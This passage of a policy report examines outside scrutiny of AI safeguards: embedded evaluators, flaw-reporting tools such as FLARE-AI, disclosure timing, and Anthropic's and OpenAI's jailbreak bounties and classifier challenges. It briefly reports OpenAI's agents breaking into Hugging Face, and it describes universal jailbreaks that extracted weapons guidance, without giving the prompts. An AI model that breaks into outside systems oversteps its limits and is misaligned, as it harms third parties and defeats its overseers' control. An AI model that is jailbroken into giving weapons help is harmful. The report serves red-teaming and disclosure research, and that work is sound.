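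In July, METR proposed investigations after incidents. That month and the next, it conducted one at OpenAI with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the main model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

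In a September paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators and companies should agree on access before anything goes wrong, which would make investigations faster. It would probably also make them more independent, because a company that negotiates the questions after a breach already knows which ones would embarrass it.

They recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would see what an employee doing similar work could see, and the company would have to give specific reasons for refusing anything else. It could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to follow. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice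 matured, to a government agency.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI meets several of the paper's conditions on publication, but it lasts six weeks, so its evaluators have little opportunity to check whether OpenAI fixes what they find.

Even the full proposal wouldn't replace outside research on released safeguards. Its three priorities are how companies monitor their internal agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether the models behave as intended. These subjects are important and outsiders can barely study them, but a thorough report on all three could still omit how often a public chatbot fails.

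### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's staff to explain its systems and point out what a visitor would miss. In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can do this. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on October 1 that the company had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

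OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further explanation. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In an open letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken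 care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share information the rules protect, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what information the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

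METR's report had already come out in late August, so the dismissals didn't stop its investigation, and they didn't restrict anyone who tests ChatGPT from an ordinary account. They are likely to harm later embedded assessments, though. Even if Korbak did break a rule, colleagues who don't know which one may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share with an admitted evaluator and letting the evaluator see them.

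### Permission and its price

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. A model that finds vulnerabilities for a researcher will also find them for a thief, and a filter can't detect the user's motives. Evaluators who work on site may come across trade secrets or customers' private data. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they can take away, and imposing a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Privacy can also conflict with security. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and it admits this policy has hurt it with customers.

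These reasons justify filters, identity checks and some redactions, but not hiding a restriction from the person it affects. Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. The reasons also don't justify leaving someone who loses an account by mistake to find out from an engineer's post on X.

Evaluators that a company admits get much deeper access than outsiders, but they have fewer alternatives if they lose it. The UK AI Security Institute could do little when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. An evaluator that hopes to be invited again also has some reason to write a gentler report, even if it has full editorial control. A company that bans one outsider, by contrast, can't easily stop the others. The June order was exceptional because it removed access for all outsiders at once.

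The two kinds of research would be more useful together. An embedded evaluator could examine company records to see which layer of a safeguard changed after an outsider's report, and when work on the change began. The evaluator could also check whether known testers' accounts get special treatment. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to expand beyond internal AI use, and the handling of outside reports would be a good addition.

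## Reporting flaws that affect several developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model has to decide whether to tell other companies too, because their models often have the same flaw. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel calls such flaws "transferable" and says they can appear in systems with similar training data or designs. Flaws also spread to a developer's customers. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could reappear in dozens of products that use the same technology.

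A flaw in one model does not always appear in others. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, ran the same tests on four leading models and broke two of them for under $300 each, but the other two held, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). So a researcher who breaks one model can't tell whether others share the flaw without testing them too, and that usually means violating more companies' terms of service.

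When a flaw affects several AI developers, nobody has the job of warning all of them. In software, by contrast, CERT/CC has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. An AI developer that receives a report has little commercial reason to forward it to a competitor, so whoever found the flaw is left to warn the others.

### The 2025 proposal

Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the paper behind Longpre's talk of the same name. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, companies would open broad disclosure programmes, and a new centre would pass reports to everyone affected.

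The standard report matters more when a flaw affects several companies. If it records the steps to reproduce the flaw and how often they work, a second developer can run the same steps on its own model and compare the rates, which it couldn't do from an email with a screenshot.

The disclosure programmes would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would include a legal safe harbor. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report flaws anonymously and still talk to the company while it reproduces and fixes them, which a plain email address does not support.

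The most ambitious part is the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to the affected developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and after a delay to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle developers' requests for more time. Stanford HAI describes the centre as a sort of public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' responses to them. Such a record would help show whether developers fix the flaws reported to them.

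The centre couldn't force a developer to fix anything, so like CERT/CC it would have to rely on the developer's goodwill and the prospect of publication. The evidence from software is mildly encouraging, since Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the report. But a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be worth stealing, so the centre would need better security than most academic projects have.

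### What the existing channels ask for

Longpre and several of the same co-authors then built FLARE-AI, a tool for writing and sending the reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. The table shows seven of them and FLARE-AI.

| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
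|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, form on HackerOne | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability form | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
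| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports. Nine provide a path to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. These figures describe the systems' stated procedures, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They checked most of the forms in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic has since opened another channel.

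Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some were security researchers, who tried an early version of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted a long one. Academics pointed out that a fault such as flattering the user can look trivial in one conversation and be serious across millions, so the form now covers harm to individuals and harm to society separately.

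From the survey and the consultation, Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

- Researchers don't know where to report. Many hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew of CERT/CC.
- The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Google's programme defines four categories of attack by prompt and accepts only three.
- Forms omit details that developers need. A developer may need the model's version, the country, and whether the tester used the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public.
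- Reports stay with whoever receives them, and no common format lets one organisation's software read another's reports.
- Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on sexual images of children, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence.

### How FLARE-AI classifies and sends a report

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities.

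The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone would be a vulnerability, a word that FLARE-AI uses more broadly than traditional security researchers do. The form then shows only the questions that fit that type. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. Once the reporter names the affected systems, the form shows the company policies that the flaw may violate and suggests organisations to notify.

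The result is a file that people and software can read. FLARE-AI can convert it into the formats that CERT/CC and other bodies use. The reporter can download the file without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, then choose who receives it. This avoids one large store of reports on unrepaired flaws, although every recipient still has to protect its own copy.

The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of organisations, but the tool can't do this yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, calling it a demo that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them. For all others, it produces a file and a list of suggested recipients. The project doesn't appear to have published any figures since then on how many reports people have filed or what happened to them.

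No one has shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The trials with security researchers identified confusing terms and missing options in the form, but didn't compare it with existing ones. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work. A fairly cheap first test would be to give researchers the same known flaws, randomly assign half the researchers to FLARE-AI and half to the existing channels, and count how many affected developers receive a report that lets them reproduce the flaw.

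### One jailbreak in three companies' models

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channels through which a researcher could, in August 2026, report a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have experience reporting flaws, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

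The researcher can apply to OpenAI's bounty programme for biological risks, but it is unclear whether they could still warn Google after signing the programme's non-disclosure agreement. It may therefore be safer to tell the other companies first, but then OpenAI would be the last to learn of a flaw in its own model.

Google excludes jailbreaks of this kind from its vulnerability programme and relies on reporting tools inside its products. The researcher can give the answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form for unlawful content. Neither option has a place to describe the method or guarantees a response.

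SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models' behaviour. Barton-Cooper emailed one in October 2025 with redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The researcher has reported the flaw through an application, a thumbs-down rating and an email. None of the companies knows that the others have the same flaw, and they haven't agreed on a publication date.

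A researcher's options also depend on what the jailbreak helps with. If the jailbreak had made Claude Fable 5 help with hacking, the researcher could have used a programme that Anthropic announced in June 2026. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for biological and similar weapons does not give researchers these freedoms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure, which is plausible, since Anthropic announced the hacking programme and the end of the export controls in the same post.

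With FLARE-AI, the researcher names all three models, answers the opening questions and writes one report. The form then suggests the three companies, CERT/CC and some incident databases as recipients. The researcher should check that list, because a working weapons jailbreak doesn't belong in a public database. If delivery worked fully, all three companies would get the same evidence at about the same time, and CERT/CC could negotiate a common publication date.

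In the demo, the researcher may still have to deliver the file by hand, which for Google would mean using the thumbs-down button again. OpenAI and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design, but xAI wasn't consulted. Even if the file reached every company, none would be obliged to reply.

When a flaw affects only three companies, writing one report instead of three saves a modest amount of time, which is welcome but matters less than whether anyone responds. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If that means eight hours, each report takes about 40 minutes, so writing two fewer saves about 80 minutes.

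### Who might coordinate the response

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and later publish how long each developer took to fix it. Participating companies would pay for the bounties. The common scale would help most, because each company now judges the seriousness of its own flaws, often by unpublished criteria. But identity checks would exclude people who report only if they can stay anonymous, and a body that depends on developers' money might hesitate to embarrass them.

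The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has already brokered an agreement under which the companies can privately share information about flaws that affect several of them. Outsiders can't see how often they do so, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish that figure.

A common scale for rating jailbreaks is further along. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft that rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system with similar criteria in November.

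Anthropic's draft gives a low score to a jailbreak that provides only what other available tools, including other AI models, already provide. If a rival model counts as an available tool even when it needs the same jailbreak, every developer that shares the flaw could point to the others and call it minor. The final version should not count such models as available tools.

A bill in Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting programme. It was introduced in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* mentions common definitions and a national database. According to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, the programme would let developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. Companies could then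 learn from each other's reports, but it isn't clear that outsiders could file them.

### Why deadlines are harder to set than in software

Project Zero's 90-day deadline works because a software vendor can usually fix a vulnerability and others can check that the attack no longer works. A model, by contrast, may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and often the developer can only make compliance less likely. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

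Google cites this difficulty as its reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, saying that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different flaws. A new filter can quickly catch a particular way of disguising a request, but a model that encourages delusions may need retraining. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

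A quick fix may also be too narrow. Anthropic, for example, responded to Amazon's report with a classifier aimed at one technique. If three developers each build a filter against the same few examples, a small change of wording might get past all three filters. A researcher who promises to wait for a fix should therefore agree with the developers beforehand on what counts as a fix.

Developers may not agree on whether something is a flaw. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, which it publishes anyway, while another company may regard its own as confidential. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found similar disagreement in the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six of the companies had no reporting channel, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws specifically. Policies that addressed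 such flaws accepted reports of model theft through repeated queries 90% of the time, but reports of harmful output only 45% of the time and jailbreaks 27%.

The more developers a flaw affects, the less likely they are to have all fixed it by a given date. Suppose each has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 60 days, independently of the others. The chance that all n developers fix it in time is 0.8ⁿ, or 51% for three and 11% for ten. A researcher who waits for every fix before publishing could wait indefinitely, and the companies that acted promptly would get no public credit in the meantime. A fixed deadline prevents the slowest company from holding up publication, but its users may still be exposed when the deadline passes.

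### When to publish and how much

The case for delaying publication is strongest for a jailbreak that anyone could copy and use to cause serious harm. If the jailbreak works on several models, a post about one of them also reveals how to attack the others. Privately notifying every affected developer gives them all a chance to act before the details are public.

Early publication makes more sense when no fix is likely soon. Keeping quiet about a chatbot that gives bad advice to suicidal users doesn't protect those users, and publicity may help their families choose a safer product. It can also pressure a company that ignores private reports, as SpaceXAI seems to have ignored Barton-Cooper's.

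Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, applies both arguments by separating two kinds of flaw. The nonprofit generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines to include universal jailbreaks and serious safeguard failures involving hacking or biology. It normally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless a developer is making a real effort and both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected. For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, hate speech or harmful mental health advice, it decides case by case, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would help the public.

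Transluce may also skip the advance notice if a developer offers researchers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a small incentive to protect researchers, but it may harm users if the flaw is dangerous. Transluce acknowledges that a binding agreement with a developer may prevent it from following its own policy. That exception has become more relevant since Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI.

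Developers' own rules are less consistent. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, when Anthropic finds a vulnerability in someone else's software, it aims to share the details with defenders after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or when a patch comes out. Yet its bounty programme for weapons jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the prompts should stay secret because a weapons jailbreak is more dangerous than most software bugs, but that danger doesn't justify concealing that the flaw existed or how long it took to fix.

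A researcher can often publish the failure rates on time and give the full method only to the developers. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack prompts even from the developers, so it can later check whether they fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts they were shown. Withholding prompts makes the developers' work slightly harder but makes the retest much more informative.

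### How developers reply to private reports

No study appears to have tracked private flaw reports to AI developers to measure how quickly the companies replied and how many flaws they fixed. Piao and colleagues compared only what companies' policies promise. Project Zero, by contrast, can compare report dates with repair dates.

Developers' responses to reported flaws vary. Piao and colleagues recount that a research team led by Boucher told several companies about an attack that hid invisible characters in text to fool their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers and says they listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee action.

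Evaluators to whom developers have given access have had more success getting flaws fixed. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a case in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could succeed about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. But these were partly conventional security flaws, which are easier to patch than a model's behaviour, and the report came from a government body already working with the company. The case shows that OpenAI can act quickly, but not that it would do so for a report from someone it doesn't know.

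Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could be used against them in court. They offer no direct evidence that this is why any particular company didn't respond, and a company with too few staff to handle reports would look the same from outside. Legal risk could also encourage companies to respond, because a company can hardly claim later that it wasn't told if CERT/CC and two competitors hold dated copies of the same report.

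FLARE-AI could collect much of the missing data if reporters let it log when they sent each report, when each developer first replied, and what the developer said it had done. Researchers would also have to retest the flaws to check whether developers had fixed them.

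## Company bounties and public challenges

People who enter a company's bug bounty or public challenge are allowed to test its safeguards in ways its ordinary terms forbid, and the company promises to read what they submit. But they aren't quite outside researchers, because the company pays them, sets their task, and decides what the public hears afterwards.

Anthropic has published much more about its programmes than OpenAI has about its own. In a public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025, four entrants cleared every level.

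### How the classifiers work

The challenge tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters placed around a Claude model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block in a particular field. In chemistry, for example, it allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model then writes many example requests and answers, some that should be allowed and some that should be blocked. Software translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.

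Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears, repeatedly estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples without retraining Claude itself.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic set a very strict threshold for a prototype and tested the prototype in a two-month private bounty. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype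 also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was of little use as a product.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% on Claude alone to 4.4% with the classifiers on, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

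### The February 2025 challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader judged whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. There was no prize until February 5, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

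Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close to finding one. It paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who hadn't won the advertised ones.

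Anthropic's chart of the results also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count of participants seems to leave out anyone who failed at that level. Everyone counted had obtained at least one answer that the grader marked as harmful, and about 1.2% of them obtained all eight.

This supports Willison's complaint, made when the challenge opened, that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal even though a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic later argued, in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, that making a biological weapon takes months and dozens of questions, so a person without expertise would need a method that kept working and didn't spoil the quality of the answers. That is a good reason to pay more for universal jailbreaks, but a weaker one for calling a safeguard robust when it has failed on half the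 questions. Anthropic also admits it isn't sure that short exchanges are harmless.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as it found them. On the other hand, the pay worked out at about $15 an hour, and most entrants got nothing. A more determined attacker might continue for more than a week. The late run of successes may mean that entrants were learning, or that the prize money had attracted better ones.

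### What Anthropic added to later models

In May 2025, Anthropic ran another private bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). On May 22, a little over three months after the public challenge, it released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers in place. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the bounty and other tests had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that the company had identified fixes for them. Later models with the same level of protection include Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the smaller Haiku 4.5 without it because it considers that model less dangerous.

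A research prototype had become part of a product, which was progress. But the first classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, and the questions in the February challenge were about chemical weapons, so repeating it on Opus 4 would not have shown whether the classifiers had improved.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers, which judged the request and the answer separately. The new design reads them together, which makes disguised meanings easier to spot but costs more. To keep the cost down, a simple detector first screens every conversation, using calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

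Paid testers attacked the old design, two intermediate versions and the final one. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
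|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic now puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer versions had 8 such vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If the discoveries were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the new approach is probably stronger.

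For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and clearer instructions should have made attacks easier to find, so the table may understate the improvement. However, the replacement questions may have been harder.

Anthropic's claim about wrongful refusals needs more caution. It announced that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from an earlier system with different rules and a much smaller sample. The old design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, the rate fell by about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

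A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak can also be misleading. Bounty entrants found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the two-stage version. According to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found one for the final version after about 1,700 hours of testing, but bounty entrants had not found one for the two-stage version either.

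### What Anthropic credits to the challenge

After the February challenge, Anthropic said the results had given it valuable insights that it would use in future versions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credited the entrants with helping to strengthen Claude's protections, although HackerOne ran the programme and sells such services. Still, the methods Anthropic listed as most successful in February overlap with the weaknesses the new design addresses.

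Anthropic credits the new design to "additional adversarial testing", which could include the challenge, the private bounties or its own staff's work. Cunningham and colleagues thank HackerOne's testers, FAR.AI and the British and American government institutes, and Anthropic also says the institutes' findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. When the challenge opened, the company already hoped to use classifiers to meet its own rules for releasing more capable models, so the challenge didn't cause it to deploy them. The challenge probably helped, but nobody can separate its contribution from that of the other testing.

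The continuing bounty is more clearly connected to later safeguards. Anthropic gives approved entrants free access to a model and can train its safeguards on their attempts. It says an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before introducing a significantly changed system. In the Opus 4.6 risk report, Anthropic says it had fixed every jailbreak it learned of through the bounty and other outside testing except the most recent, which it was still working on.

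In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers within days or weeks of a jailbreak's discovery. It acknowledged in its later report that privately discovered jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but gave no times, so outsiders can't tell whether the fixes took weeks or months.

An outsider also can't rely on the company's word that a flaw is fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item relaying an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes how a researcher and colleagues from CERT at Carnegie Mellon found seven jailbreaks that worked on various language models, two of them on Claude. The researcher reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the researcher retried one and said that the same prompts still worked and that the company hadn't replied to emails about it. This is a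 second-hand account of one side of a dispute. Some of the harmful topics, such as illegal drugs, are outside the range of the weapons classifiers, so the account isn't evidence that those classifiers failed. But if it is accurate, a retest with the original prompts would have caught the mistake.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run a series of private bounties for biological risk. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025), opened in July 2025, and OpenAI (2025) repeated it for GPT-5 a month later. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop app. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the series a continuing programme and doubled the top reward. The table compares these bounties with Anthropic's programmes and OpenAI's separate bounty for safety flaws.

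| Programme | Target | Who may enter | Top reward | Confidentiality | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 8 chemical questions | Public | $20,000 | Disclosure policy | Participants, hours, winners, payments |
| Anthropic, continuing | 8 biological questions | Approved applicants | $45,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Partial |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 10 biological and chemical questions | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
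| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 biological and chemical questions | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 biological questions, one app | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
| OpenAI, continuing from July 2026 | Biological questions, GPT-5.6 onwards | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
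| OpenAI, safety flaws, March 2026 | Mainly AI agents and account protections | Public | $7,500 | Security bounty rules | None found |

OpenAI's first three biological bounties promised $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. Any reward for another would have been at OpenAI's discretion, even if it exploited a different weakness. The continuing programme no longer limits the reward to the first finder. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak and pays smaller amounts for partial ones, which gives people a reason to report failures that would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing prize.

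OpenAI's choice of target also limits what can be learned from the results. If nobody managed to break GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app, that would reveal little about the safeguards in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's public safety bounty is mainly about AI agents. A reported method for hijacking another person's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to check but leaves out some serious flaws. A method that worked one time in five wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who used it on 1,000 people would succeed about 200 times.

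*OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum payment of $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems. According to SecurityWeek, the programme mostly follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty. It excludes jailbreaks, which is sensible for the examples OpenAI gives, because they produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. But someone with a dangerous universal jailbreak must get into a private programme to be sure of qualifying for payment.

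OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people entered its biological bounties, whether anyone won or what it changed as a result. It has kept count for its security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

### Whether bounties hold companies to account

Bounties help developers find flaws in safeguards. They attract people who might otherwise sell a jailbreak or post it online, and they let a developer test a safeguard before relying on it. Anthropic also looks for black markets in jailbreaks, partly to check whether criminals pay more than it does.

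Company bounties and public challenges are less useful for accountability, because the company defines failure. In Anthropic's first bounty, one entrant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software bug that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and they didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. That was fair for a study of the classifiers, but a user with harmful intentions wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Anthropic did disclose the bug and recommend testing the surrounding software too.

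Companies also have practical reasons to choose the entrants. Anthropic said it made its May 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. Vetting keeps out some people who want the harmful answers for themselves. But it also lets the company leave out critics, and outsiders can't check whether it has done so. The February challenge shows that an open contest can work, at least on a demonstration system for a limited time.

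The danger of weapons jailbreaks justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but OpenAI's agreements also cover all "findings" and "communications". Under those terms, an entrant who believed OpenAI had ignored a serious report couldn't say so publicly without the company's permission.

Anthropic was much more open about the February challenge. Within days it published the participation figures, named the winners and acknowledged that participants had beaten the challenge. It also disclosed that its automated grader would have decided 0.26% of submissions differently if rerun. A company could publish the same information for every bounty, along with the date of each report, the date of the fix and the result of a retest by someone it doesn't pay.

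## Tests of consumer chatbots by campaign groups and journalists

Campaign groups and journalists usually test chatbots without asking the company first. They open ordinary accounts, type what a troubled teenager or a confused voter might type, and publish the answers. Companies often reply, sometimes correctly, that the testers didn't use the product as real customers do.

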